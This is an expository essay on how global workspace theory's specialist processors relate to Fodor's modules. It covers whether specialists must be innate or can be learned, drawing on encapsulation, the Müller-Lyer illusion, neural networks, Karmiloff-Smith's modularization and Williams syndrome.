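# Learned and Innate Specialists in Global Workspace Theory

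## Fodor's modules and the specialists of a global workspace

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness from cognitive psychology. According to the theory, a mind contains many specialized systems that work at the same time and mostly without awareness, plus one shared store of small capacity, the global workspace. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and is broadcast widely to the specialized systems. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed the theory in the 1980s and set it out at length in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). Starting in the late 1990s, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed a neural version, the global neuronal workspace.

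Baars wrote of a "distributed society of specialists". Each specialist is a processor that does one kind of task and exchanges information with a global workspace. Other workspace theorists call specialists processors or modules.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) argued in *The Modularity of Mind* that perception and language depend on separate systems, which he called modules. He took these modules to be innate and hardwired, meaning roughly that they develop without being learned and that dedicated neural circuits carry them out. The claim that a global workspace has modules is easy to confuse with the claim that it has Fodor's modules, but the two differ a good deal.

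### A name at a party

A guest at a party is listening to a friend. The guest ignores another conversation behind them and could not repeat it afterwards. Then someone in that conversation says the guest's name, and the guest hears it.

Several specialists were running in parallel before the name came up. Some separated the voices in the room by pitch and direction, others identified the friend's words and face, and others kept the guest upright. At least one must also have been processing the ignored conversation, because, as the Psychonomic Society's *News from the Cocktail Circuit* points out, a listener can pick out the name only by processing the surrounding speech far enough to distinguish the name from the other words and noises.

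How far the brain processes ignored speech remains in dispute, as *Linguistic processing of task-irrelevant speech at a cocktail party* describes. On one view, ignored speech gets only sensory analysis, and any linguistic processing requires attention. However, background speech disturbs people's work more when they can understand it than when it is in a foreign language or scrambled beyond recognition, though the disturbance may come from familiar speech sounds rather than whole words. In laboratory versions of the cocktail party, only a minority of listeners notice their own name. Hearing one's name at a party illustrates the theory but does not prove it.

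The friend's sentence occupies the workspace, which can hold only one coherent content at a time, so the guest's name must compete with it. The specialist that recognizes the name produces a strong signal because a lifetime of use has made that sound important. The name's stronger signal displaces the sentence from the workspace, and the guest stops following what the friend was saying.

In the last step, broadcast, the workspace sends the name to many specialists at once, including ones that had no part in recognizing it. Memory supplies the owner of the voice. The motor system turns the head. The guest feels pleased or worried, and can tell the friend, "Someone just mentioned me." Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, list five kinds of neural system that must be connected to the workspace for this to happen: perceptual circuits, motor circuits,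 long-term memory, circuits that evaluate, and circuits that direct attention. A system without such a connection can never contribute to conscious content, however hard a person introspects. Their example is the brainstem circuitry that controls blood pressure, which does one kind of task well but is not a specialist of the workspace.

In the neuronal version of the theory, Dehaene and Naccache describe the workspace as a set of neurons with long-distance connections. These neurons are found in many brain areas, especially densely in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, and only a changing fraction of them takes part at any moment. Entry to the workspace is all or nothing. Dehaene calls it "ignition" in the slides of a February 2026 lecture, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* Activity passes up from the specialists to the workspace neurons and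 back down, and past a certain threshold this loop sustains itself. Below the threshold, the workspace neurons respond briefly, the activity dies away, and the person reports nothing.

In 1998 Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Changeux built an early computer simulation of this division of labour, using the Stroop test. In the test, a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "blue" in green, and has to name the ink. Reading the word is the habitual response, so the word specialist tends to determine the answer. In the model, workspace neurons amplified the colour specialist and suppressed the word specialist, and the network answered "green". The workspace neurons were active while the network searched for the right way to do the task and while doing it still took effort. As the task became routine, their activity declined and the specialists performed it without them.

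### Fodor's nine features

Fodor had a different problem in view. He wanted to know which parts of the mind work as self-contained mechanisms, and his answer was the "input systems", which turn signals from the senses into a description of the world: what objects are out there, what sentence somebody has just uttered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the nine features by which he characterized such systems, in his own order:

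1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or the structure of sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right stimulus turns up. A native speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: its intermediate steps are closed to introspection, and only the end product reaches awareness.
4. Fast processing: it finishes in about half a second or less.
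5. Informational encapsulation: while processing, it cannot use information stored outside it.
6. Shallow outputs: its results are cheap to compute and fairly general, at the level of "dog" or "chair" and not of "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: it has circumscribed neural circuitry of its own.
8. Characteristic breakdown patterns: damage can remove this one ability and spare the rest, as in prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition.
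9. Characteristic pace and sequence of development: it matures on much the same schedule in everyone. Children produce single words at around 12 months, telegraphic speech at 18 and complex grammar at 24.

The ninth feature stands for innateness. Fodor holds that experience triggers the development of such a system, but that the system does not get its structure by learning.

A system need not have all nine features to be a module. Fodor declined to define "module" strictly and asked only that a system be modular "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean having most of the features to an appreciable degree, with some counting for more than others. Taken literally, this allows for a learned module, so long as it scores well on the other eight. But the same book also contains a shorter formula, in which modular systems are "domain specific, innately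 specified, hardwired, autonomous, and not assembled". Most of these terms concern origin and construction, and people who remember Fodor's modules as innate by definition are probably remembering this formula. Later writers have used the word more loosely still. Evolutionary psychologists in particular apply it to systems for reasoning and planning, which Fodor thought were not modular at all.

### Encapsulation and the Müller-Lyer illusion

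Fodor suspected that informational encapsulation might be the most important feature of modules. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which shows two horizontal lines of equal length. One line has fins that splay outwards beyond its ends, and it looks longer than the other, whose fins fold back over it. It still looks longer after the viewer has measured both lines and found them equal, because the visual system estimates length without using the viewer's belief that they are equal.

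Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, introduces the general idea with reflexes. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even though you know the friend would never hurt you, because the blink reflex has no access to that knowledge. Perception is more complex than a reflex. The pattern of light on the retina underdetermines the scene, so the visual system has to use additional information to infer what is there. Many psychologists had concluded from this that perception draws on everything a person knows. Fodor replied that perception might use no background information, some of it, or all of it. The need for inference rules out the first option, and the persistence of illusions counts against the third. That leaves the second, a system that makes inferences from a restricted stock of premises.

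Fodor pictured a module as a special-purpose computer with its own private database. It can consult that database and the current input, but not everything the rest of the mind knows. He thought this made ecological sense, since "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." In thinking, by contrast, nothing fixes in advance which beliefs can be relevant. A chess player choosing a move may draw on beliefs about the position, the opponent, the opponent's beliefs and whether winning matters today.

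The evidence for strict encapsulation is weaker than the illusion suggests, even for the systems Fodor had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects cases that are hard to reconcile with it. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth forming "ga" while a recording plays "ba" hear "da". A defender can answer that speech perception is one encapsulated system that takes input from both eyes and ears. That answer does not explain an experiment in which a cough replaced the first sound of a word. Listeners who heard "the *eel is on the axle" filled in "wheel", and those who heard "the *eel is on the orange" filled in "peel". Both are English words, so a stored vocabulary would not be enough to choose between them. The meaning of the sentence seems to have reached the system that identifies speech sounds.

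In a 1966 study, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits found that susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with culture and age. Western adults were more susceptible than most others, hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were almost immune, and within a culture children tended to see the illusion more strongly than adults. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich argued in 2006 that years of experience therefore shape how people see the figure. They added that none of these findings establishes that a belief can change how the figure looks at the moment of seeing, and that the findings suggest susceptibility varies considerably only during a critical stage of development. So the visual system may be closed to a person's current beliefs, as the persistence of the illusion suggests, and still owe part of its structure to what that person saw while growing up. Defenders of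 Fodor can accept this, since most accounts of innateness leave the environment some role, but encapsulation by itself seems to be poor evidence that a system is innate.

Encapsulation is also hard to reconcile with broadcast. A person who has just measured the two lines is conscious that they are equal. According to workspace theory, the workspace broadcasts that knowledge to the specialists, including vision, yet the lines still look unequal. Perhaps the broadcast never reaches the part of vision that estimates length, or perhaps it arrives in a form that part cannot use. The Stroop simulation worked roughly in the second way, since the workspace neurons raised or lowered a specialist's activity but gave it no new premises. In either case, specialists must be open enough to receive something from the workspace, so a perfectly sealed module would be a bad specialist.

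### What workspace theorists borrowed

Workspace theorists openly borrowed the word "module" from Fodor. Dehaene and Naccache's paper has a section titled "The modularity of mind", which cites Fodor's book, along with Baars and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, for the idea that unconscious processing relies on many dedicated processors. In the 2026 slides, Dehaene still adds "Cf. Fodor's Modularity of mind" when he introduces Baars's specialized processors, with face recognition and spatial orientation as his examples.

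Dehaene and Naccache also borrowed Fodor's view that thought and the forming of beliefs are not modular. Fodor remarked that cognitive science had made almost no progress in understanding these processes. Dehaene and Naccache follow their section on modules with one on "the apparent non-modularity of the conscious mind". They propose that it comes about because the workspace gives modules that do not ordinarily exchange information access to one another's contents.

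Dehaene and Naccache mention three psychological marks of a module: encapsulation, domain specificity and automatic processing. They leave out innateness, an omission that is hard to see in a "cf." to Fodor. They write that a complex process can run unconsciously if it has neural pathways "either established by evolution, laid down during development, or automatized by learning." Their list of such processes includes word reading as well as face perception and the control of posture. Working out 21 minus 8 is a far simpler computation, but it takes conscious effort because most people have never automatized it.

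The history of the workspace supports the same conclusion. Baars took the architecture from artificial intelligence, where Allen Newell and his colleagues had shown that specialist programs with separate sources of knowledge could share information through a common workspace and solve problems that none could solve alone. Dehaene still describes current machines as built from modular, special-purpose programs, one of which may hold information that the others lack, and asks what a car would need in order to be aware of its own low-fuel light. Programmers wrote these modules, so nobody supposes that they are innate in Fodor's sense or that they acquired their functions by learning.

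### Networks that learn, and the question

Software can learn abilities that no programmer wrote into it. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the results and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the signals, the w's the weights and b the constant. Designers choose the architecture, meaning how many units there are and which connect to which, but training sets the weights, which usually start as random numbers. The training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that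 reduces the error. The new weight equals the old weight minus η · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w its slope with respect to that weight, and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this procedure over a great many examples is called gradient descent. If a group of units ends up handling one kind of task and little else, that specialization may have come about entirely in training, without anyone having planned it.

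If the specialists of a workspace must be innate and hardwired, as in Fodor's formula, then learned skills cannot supply them. A fluent reader's word recognition would not qualify, however fast and automatic it had become, and neither would anything in a network that acquired its specialization starting from random weights. Whole classes of systems would lack a workspace because of their history, regardless of how they worked.

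If it doesn't matter whether a specialist is innate or learned, workspace theory needs some other test of what counts as one. Doing one kind of task is far too weak a test, because a single neuron that responds to vertical edges would pass it. Fodor's list offers several candidates, including encapsulation, a narrow domain, and the possibility of losing one ability while the others survive. These tests do not pick out the same systems. Speech perception, for example, has a narrow domain, but it does not clearly pass the test of encapsulation because information from the rest of the sentence affects it.

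## What Fodor meant by innate, hardwired and not assembled

Fodor's short formula for a module is a set of answers to five questions. Fodor suggested asking them of any cognitive system, and he expected the answers to be matters of degree:

1. Is the system domain specific, or do its operations apply to many subject matters?
2. Is it innately specified, or did some kind of learning form its structure?
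3. Is it assembled from more elementary processes, or do its basic operations correspond fairly directly to operations of the nervous system?
4. Is it hardwired, meaning that specific, localized and elaborately structured neural systems carry it out, or does it run on neural tissue that could equally well have done something else?
5. Is it autonomous, or does it share resources such as memory and attention with other systems?

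The formula calls modules autonomous, but Fodor soon gave up that claim. In a 1985 reply to critics, he wrote that he was neutral about whether modules compete with other systems for attention, because what mattered to him was their limited access to information.

People who say that a module has a "fixed architecture" may mean that it is innate, hardwired or not assembled. Innateness concerns the system's history. Hardwiring concerns where in the brain the system runs and how much structure the circuitry there has. Whether a system is assembled depends on how its operations relate to simpler ones underneath. Two of the nine features that Fodor introduced later in the book overlap with these. Fixed neural architecture is more or less the same as hardwiring, and a characteristic pace of development is a sign of innateness, but not proof of it. For example, in a country where school starts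 at six, most children begin to read at about the same age because that is when they are taught.

What is innate can also be either information or a mechanism. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that children are born with information about what human languages can be like, which they combine with the speech they hear. Fodor found much of this persuasive, but he thought of his own modules as mechanisms, and he illustrated the difference with memory. People can repeat only about seven unrelated items after hearing them once. It is more natural to explain this limit by a mechanism with limited capacity than by an innate belief in a rule to stop at seven. Fodor thought that memory might well be innate, but it deals with every subject matter, so innateness alone does not make a system a module.

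### A calculator and a Turing machine

Fodor illustrates "assembled" with two imaginary machines that both obey the instruction "add m to n". In one, addition is a single basic operation, which the machine might perform by measuring voltages in a circuit. The other works like a Turing machine that simulates a pocket calculator. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, following a table of simple rules. To add 2 and 3, it might start with a tape that has two strokes, then a blank, then three strokes. It moves to the blank, writes a stroke there, moves to the end and erases one stroke, which leaves five. None of its rules is an instruction to add, so it assembles addition from moving, writing and erasing.

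Both machines give the same answers and can run the same programs. In computer science terms, they have the same virtual architecture. A user typing in sums could not tell them apart by their output, but anyone who opened them up could.

Fodor uses "hardwired" in two senses. In the passage about the two machines, he calls the one with built-in addition "hardwired", and two pages later he explains hardwiring as a close match between a system's physical and virtual architecture. In this sense, hardwired is the opposite of assembled. In the five questions, however, hardwiring means having specific, localized and elaborate neural systems, and whether something is assembled is a separate question. For example, a small, dedicated circuit that added numbers in many tiny steps would be both hardwired in this second sense and assembled.

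### Three analyses of innateness

Fodor's account of innateness relies on a contrast between triggering and learning. When people learn something, the content of their experience explains the content of what they learn. For example, a child learns to call an animal "dog" by hearing others call it that. A trigger only has to start a process, and it need not resemble the outcome, just as a light switch need not resemble light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls triggering a brute-causal process.

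The philosopher André Ariew instead analyses innateness as canalization, a term from developmental biology. A trait is canalized to the extent that development produces it despite differences in the environment. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had a similar idea of "innately channeled" modules. His *Moderately massive modularity* describes them as developing in a distinctive sequence that environmental variation does little to disturb.

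The philosopher Richard Samuels argues that innate structures are psychologically primitive. Psychologists need such a structure in their theories but must leave it to biologists to explain how people acquire it. Samuels adds that people must acquire the structure in the normal course of development. Otherwise, if a pill rewired someone's brain so that they knew Latin, that knowledge would wrongly count as innate, because psychologists could not explain how the person acquired it.

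These analyses can disagree about an ordinary case. Three-month-old infants expect unsupported objects to fall, according to research discussed in Butterfill's *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?* (2007). Suppose infants get this expectation by watching things fall. Then they have learned it, and psychologists can explain how, so it is neither triggered nor psychologically primitive. But because things fall everywhere on Earth, almost any childhood would produce it, which makes it highly canalized and so innate by Ariew's standard.

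Reading is a clearer test than vision of what learning can produce, because it is not innate on any of these analyses. People learn to read, psychologists can explain much of how they do it, and a child who never sees writing never develops the ability.

### Why the properties should go together

An assembled machine can behave exactly like one that wasn't assembled, so Fodor asked why psychologists should care which kind the mind is. He thought many of them liked the idea of assembly because it seemed to leave room for learning. If a mental faculty consists of simple elements, perhaps experience put them together.

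The associationists, from David Hume in the 18th century to the behaviourists of the 20th, held a version of this view. They thought the mind links ideas or responses that often occur close together in experience. Someone who has often seen lightning before hearing thunder comes to think of thunder on seeing lightning. The mind acquires a copy of a regularity in the world, and it is easy to see how experience could produce one.

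Later psychologists replaced association with computation. This let them construct a process of any complexity from a few elementary operations, but Fodor argued that it also left them without a theory of learning. A programmer may be able to build a sentence parser from simple operations, but it does not follow that a child could build one from the sentences they hear. Fodor suspected that many psychologists of his day were deeply confused on this point.

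In his well-known argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Chomsky held that experience contains too little information to determine the elaborate structure of the adult mind, so the child must supply the rest. One of his examples is how children learn to form questions in English. From pairs such as "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?", a child might infer that one forms a question by moving the first "is" to the front. Applied to "The man who is tall is happy", that rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children do not seem to try this rule, although Chomsky thought that many of them would hardly ever hear a sentence that showed it to be wrong. Critics have replied that children hear such sentences more often than he supposed.

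Fodor admitted that nobody knows how to measure the relevant information in the parallel argument for perception, which makes it hard to show conclusively that such arguments are sound. They also depend on how much a learner can extract from a given experience. In 1983 Fodor could fairly complain that psychologists who built minds out of elementary computations had no theory of learning. Three years later David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that gradient descent could train networks with several layers, which can learn much more than chains of associations.

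Fodor reasoned that if learning assembles the mind's faculties, the brain should start out diffuse, with most parts able to do most jobs. Experience might change some connections, but he thought it would be "astonishing" for experience to produce specialized neural structures on a large scale. If the faculties are innate, a genetic programme could lay down large and distinct structures in advance, and there is no special reason to expect it to build them from general-purpose parts. So he expected innate systems to be hardwired and not assembled.

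Fodor had another reason for expecting modules to have their own circuitry. A process that can draw on everything a person knows needs connections to everywhere, so he expected its neural basis to be diffuse. An encapsulated process needs few outside connections, so a compact circuit can carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that encapsulation also helps explain speed, because a system with less information to consult has less to do. Both points apply equally to learned encapsulated systems, so neither depends on innateness.

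Fodor described his reasoning as a matter of "elective affinities", not proof. On page 36 of *The Modularity of Mind*, he conceded that an innate system could in principle be assembled from elementary operations, and that "learning could, in logical principle, result in elaborate and specific neural morphology". He thought neither was very likely in fact. The connection between innateness and hardwiring is therefore an empirical hypothesis.

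The table crosses a system's origin with its location in the brain.

| | Localized | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Innate | A newborn's sucking reflex, which circuits in the brainstem control | The general capacity to remember, if Fodor is right that it is innate |
| Learned | A fluent reader's recognition of printed words | A person's knowledge of history |

Fodor expected perception and language to be innate and localized, like the sucking reflex, and most learned abilities to be diffuse, like knowledge of history. Innate but diffuse systems would not trouble him much, since he thought that thinking in general has a diffuse neural basis. But he expected very few systems to be both learned and localized. Many such systems would prove him wrong, but one clear example, such as word recognition, would not, because he had already granted that they were possible.

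### Whether encapsulation needs innateness

The definition of encapsulation does not include how a system came about. If encapsulation and innateness are connected empirically, the Müller-Lyer illusion is a good place to look, because it is the standard example of encapsulation but its strength varies between cultures.

McCauley and Henrich, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, call vision synchronically penetrable if a person's current beliefs can change how the lines look now, and diachronically penetrable if long experience can change how they look. The persistence of the illusion counts against synchronic penetrability, but the differences between cultures suggest that vision is diachronically penetrable, though perhaps only in childhood. Speech sounds show much the same pattern. Many adults who grew up speaking Japanese have trouble hearing the difference between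 English "r" and "l", even when they know it exists.

McCauley and Henrich took the cultural differences as evidence that vision is not innate, but it is not clear that experience shapes vision through learning. Segall and his colleagues, who collected the data, suspected that people who grow up among rectangular buildings get used to treating angles like the fins as the corners of rooms and houses. That would be a kind of learning about the environment. But children, who have had less time to look at corners, tended to see a stronger illusion than adults of the same culture, so a simple build-up of experience cannot be the whole explanation.

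The psychologist Howard Gardner objected to Fodor that culture affects both visual illusions and the perception of speech sounds. Fodor replied that no nativist thinks innate abilities develop without any input from the environment. Everyone agrees, for example, that what children hear helps determine which language they speak. Nativists deny, at a minimum, that such effects are typically cases of learning, as opposed to something like imprinting, in which a gosling becomes attached to the first large moving thing it sees. Vision might then be what the philosopher Gabriel Segal calls a diachronic module, an innate system that is the same in everyone except for a few settings that experience fixes during development. In Chomsky's theory of language, hearing English or Japanese likewise fixes whether verbs come before or after their objects.

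This reply may well save the claim that vision is innate, but it becomes less convincing as the number of settings grows, because a system with thousands of settings, all fixed by experience, would be hard to tell apart from one that learns. Fodor acknowledged that saying exactly what the nativist denies is "a long story".

Language is a clearer case, because Fodor's own description of it includes something learned. According to Fodor, the language system has a private database that contains a grammar and a lexicon. Nobody is born knowing that "peel" is an English word, so at least that part of the database must be learned. The system can still be encapsulated, or closed to everything else the person knows, because encapsulation requires only that the database be restricted, wherever its contents came from.

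In a commentary on Fodor's book, the psychologist Mark Seidenberg argued that skilled readers recognize a word without help from the sentence around it, and that context affects only how they fit the word into the sentence afterwards. Poor readers guess more from context. If he was right, word recognition becomes more encapsulated as people learn to read well. Fodor hoped, and strongly suspected, that every word of Seidenberg's commentary was true. But when other commentators brought up reading, Fodor wrote that he did not know what to say about it, because its connections with the language system made it "a very special case".

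Two more commentators proposed that practice creates modules quite generally. Barry Schwartz thought that practice could turn pieces of ordinary thinking into modules. Robert Sternberg wanted to replace Fodor's division between perception and thought with one between automatic and controlled processes, since experts at driving, reading or physics do automatically what novices do with effort. This is close to the position of Dehaene and Naccache, who allow that learning can automatize a process until it runs unconsciously.

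Fodor found the differences between modules and well-practised skills far more interesting than the similarities, though he did not say what the differences were. Encapsulation is probably one of them. An experienced driver brakes without thinking about it, but will drive quite differently after hearing that the brakes are faulty. So practice can make a process automatic without encapsulating it from the person's beliefs. This makes Sternberg's examples of expertise weaker evidence for learned modules than Seidenberg's claim about reading.

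### Definitions without innateness

Several later writers removed innateness from the definition of a module, for different reasons. The psychologist Max Coltheart, in *Modularity and cognition* (1999), wanted a usable definition, which Fodor had declined to give. He proposed that a system is modular if and only if it is domain specific. Whether a particular module is innate, or has any of the other features on Fodor's list, then becomes a question for research. Butterfill notes that the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith similarly called innateness "orthogonal" to modularity.

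In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers adopted a conception of modules near the nativist end of the range because he found the case for innate channelling powerful, but in his 2006 book he dropped innateness, along with encapsulation, speed and shallow outputs. He wanted to argue that the mind consists entirely of modules, including the parts that reason and plan, and he recognized that this was not "remotely plausible" if "module" meant what Fodor meant. That is a good reason to use the word more loosely, but it is not evidence against innateness in perception and language, the systems Fodor was describing. Carruthers also disagrees with Coltheart, because he denies that every module is domain specific.

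The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban object to the choice between innate and learned. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), they define modules by functional specialization, meaning that a module handles particular kinds of information in particular ways because natural selection favoured the results. They require that, in a normal environment, genes and experience together reliably produce the module in each generation, even if much of the information comes from experience. They reject the idea that genes contain a blueprint for each module. They compare this reliable development with that of the heart, whose size and shape vary from person to person while its working parts stay much the same.

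Reading is a problem for this definition, since writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module. Barrett and Kurzban consider three possible explanations of how people read. Perhaps people use an object-recognition module that would have developed in the same way without writing, or perhaps learning to read alters that module. In either case, brain damage should impair reading and object recognition together. But perhaps evolution has given people a way of producing new modules for tasks that they practise a great deal. Reading would then have its own module, and a person could lose the ability to read while still recognizing objects. Barrett and Kurzban think this third explanation is quite plausible, and they point out that a single biological programme often produces many specialized things. For example, one process produces all of a person's hair follicles, and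 the immune system makes new responses to germs that no ancestor met.

Barrett and Kurzban accept that learning can build a module, but they still require the module to have an evolutionary history. A part of an artificial network that became specialized in training would not be a module by their definition, however much it behaved like one. It would be a module by Coltheart's definition, as long as it was domain specific.

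A defender of Fodor can accept much of this. Fodor treated encapsulation as essential to a module and claimed only that the other features tend to accompany it. A learned module is therefore an exception to a tendency, and critics need to show that such exceptions are common. The defender can also object that the newer definitions are too easy to satisfy. Barrett and Kurzban count everything from edge detectors in the visual system to a working-memory buffer as modular, and conclude that asking whether a system is a module is not useful. Fodor's narrower idea is riskier and more informative, because anyone who finds that a system is encapsulated can predict that it will also be fast, localized and innate.

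Butterfill explains why changing the definition cannot settle the matter. He describes Ken Cheng's experiments, in which disoriented rats could work out where they were from the shape of their surroundings, but not from features such as markings on the walls, even though they use those features for other purposes. Cheng explained this by supposing that rats have a module for location that takes in only geometric information. Butterfill argues that if "module" just means an encapsulated system, Cheng has done little more than name the rats' failure. An explanation would have to show why certain properties occur together. Butterfill suggests that modular processes, unlike thinking, are computations in a strict sense, and that this is why they are domain specific and encapsulated. If he is right, a learned process of the same kind should also have both properties.

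## How specialists form during development

Karmiloff-Smith, who called innateness "orthogonal" to modularity, thought any modules adults have must form during childhood. She trained under Jean Piaget in Geneva, and her position falls between his and Fodor's. Piaget held that children use the same mental mechanisms for every subject matter and that these mechanisms change together, in stages, whereas Fodor held that perception and language have separate mechanisms from the start. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), Karmiloff-Smith agreed with Fodor that infants have predispositions towards particular subject matters, but thought these were small and gave development only a "kickstart". She agreed with Piaget that children construct much of their mental structure, but denied that their abilities usually change all at once.

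Karmiloff-Smith once wrote that the basic syntactic part of language was "innately specified and modular", as Thomas and Johnson recount in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivisim*. Her view changed gradually, and by 1994 she was proposing that if adults have any modules at all, they result from "a process of modularization as development proceeds".

### From a bias to a specialist

In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders*, Karmiloff-Smith (1998) uses inhibition, the ability to suppress a response, to explain modularization. If the brain has a single inhibitory mechanism, damage to it will affect every ability, whereas if it has separate ones for language, movement and understanding other people, damage to one will affect only that ability. Karmiloff-Smith proposes something in between, a domain-relevant mechanism, which works best on one kind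 of input but can process others less efficiently. For example, a learning mechanism with a feedback loop can take account of what came just before, so it is better suited to sequences, such as speech or a tune, than to still pictures.

Infants' biases affect what they look at and listen to, so they get some kinds of input much more often than others. Several circuits may be able to process speech to some extent, but one with a feedback loop does it best and ends up doing more of it. With repeated use, that circuit adapts to speech and becomes less useful for anything else, until it is domain specific. As other circuits specialize in the same way, they share less of their work, and the brain becomes more compartmentalized. A stroke in adulthood can then remove one ability and spare another, even if the infant's brain had no separate part for either.

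Karmiloff-Smith's approach, which she called neuroconstructivism, differs from Fodor's nativism mainly in the role it gives experience. Fodor held that experience triggers a structure that was already specified, while Karmiloff-Smith held that experience helps form the structure. In her view, children process their surroundings differently as they grow, so the same surroundings can have different effects at different ages.

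Karmiloff-Smith based part of her case on anatomy. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain, has a similar six-layered structure almost everywhere, and in 1998 nobody had found a gene that was active in only one region of it. It therefore seemed unlikely that genes could lay down a circuit for grammar in one place. But she added that if somebody did find such a gene, she would reinterpret the finding in light of development, so genetics alone could hardly have refuted her.

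### Two channels that divide the work

Karmiloff-Smith illustrated modularization with a neural network that Randall O'Reilly and James McClelland described in 1992. The adult visual cortex has two main pathways, a dorsal one that processes where things are and a ventral one that processes what they are. Some patients with brain damage can locate objects but not identify them, and others have the reverse difficulty. Some neuropsychologists concluded that both pathways must be innate.

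The hidden layer between the network's input and output layers had two channels. Both received the same input, and they differed only in how quickly their activity changed. As the network learned, the fast channel came to represent where an object was, and the slow channel came to represent what it was.

The rough reason is that a moving object's position changes from moment to moment while its identity stays the same. A slow unit is still active when the object reaches its next position, so it can learn to respond to the object in both places. A fast unit can track the changes in position.

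The network's specialization depended on two built-in channels that differed in speed, but neither channel began with any information about objects or places. The brain might have a similar innate difference, for example in how easily neurons fire. The simulation weakens the argument that two functions must be innate if brain damage can impair one without the other, but it does not show whether the brain's own pathways develop this way.

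### Representational redescription

Modularization makes a system efficient, but it can also keep other systems from using its knowledge. Karmiloff-Smith therefore proposed a second process, representational redescription, which gradually turns information already in a cognitive system into knowledge available to that system. Once a child can do something, they recode what they know in a more general form that other parts of the mind can use and that the child may eventually be able to put into words.

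In one of her experiments, with Bärbel Inhelder, children had to balance wooden blocks on a thin metal bar. Some blocks had weights hidden at one end. Four- and five-year-olds managed by feel, sliding each block along until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds were in some respects worse, because they had formed a theory that things balance in the middle and kept trying the middle. Eight- and nine-year-olds thought about the weight first, and some could explain that a block may be heavier on one side. The youngest and oldest children both succeeded, but they relied on different knowledge.

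In another study, Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a person "that does not exist". Those aged four to six changed the size or shape of a part, such as the head, but drew the parts in their usual order. Those aged eight to ten moved parts around or added new ones, such as a second head. Karmiloff-Smith suspected that the younger children could run their drawing procedure only from beginning to end, so she asked another group of the same age to draw a man with two heads. When the first child began to draw a second head, Karmiloff-Smith thought her hypothesis was wrong. But the child then ran the whole procedure again, slowly drawing a second body with its own arms and legs, and six of the other seven children did the same.

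According to Thomas and Johnson, Karmiloff-Smith saw Dehaene's global workspace, late in her career, as a possible brain basis for redescription. Both make information from one specialist available to others, but broadcast takes a fraction of a second, while redescription may take years. A workspace could broadcast a finished drawing of a man without giving other specialists any access to the steps that produced it. For those steps to enter the workspace, something must first put them into a form that can be broadcast, and redescription might do this.

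Nobody has worked out how redescription would happen. In *Quo vadis modularity in the 2020s?*, Thomas and Brady describe how Karmiloff-Smith asked Michael Thomas, then a researcher in her unit, to build a computer model of it. Thomas got stuck choosing between two mechanisms. A system might reorganize its own knowledge after it has mastered a task, but then it is unclear what would drive it to do so. Or unused connections to other systems might grow stronger once the first system has something they can use. Without an answer, redescription describes how children change more than it explains the change.

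### Williams syndrome and the argument from selective deficits

When brain damage removes one ability in an adult and leaves the rest intact, neuropsychologists often infer that the ability had its own module. In the 1990s some researchers extended this reasoning to children with genetic disorders. If a faulty gene leaves a child without one ability, they argued, then genes must normally specify a module for it.

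The psychologist Steven Pinker supported this argument with two disorders. In Williams syndrome, which affects about one birth in 20,000, one copy of chromosome 7 lacks some 27 genes. Karmiloff-Smith reported that people with the syndrome have IQs between 45 and 87, mostly in the 50s. They are very poor at numbers, planning and spatial tasks such as construction, but they often speak fluently and recognize faces well. Children with specific language impairment show roughly the opposite pattern, with poor language and better non-verbal abilities. Pinker saw this contrast as a sign of two separate innate systems, either of which could fail while the other still worked.

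Karmiloff-Smith questioned whether people with Williams syndrome had intact abilities in the areas where they did well. They scored as well as controls on a standard test of face recognition, but they mostly recognized faces feature by feature, whereas controls mostly recognized a face as a whole, by the arrangement of its parts.

Turning a face upside down disrupts its overall arrangement, and most people then recognize it much less well. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces*, which reviews earlier research, notes that the evidence for this effect in Williams syndrome is weak. Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the brains of people with Williams syndrome. Their response to faces was less concentrated in the right hemisphere than usual, and it differed less from their response to cars and houses. In *Face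 processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy*, D'Souza, Cole and colleagues (2015) found that the difference is already present in infants.

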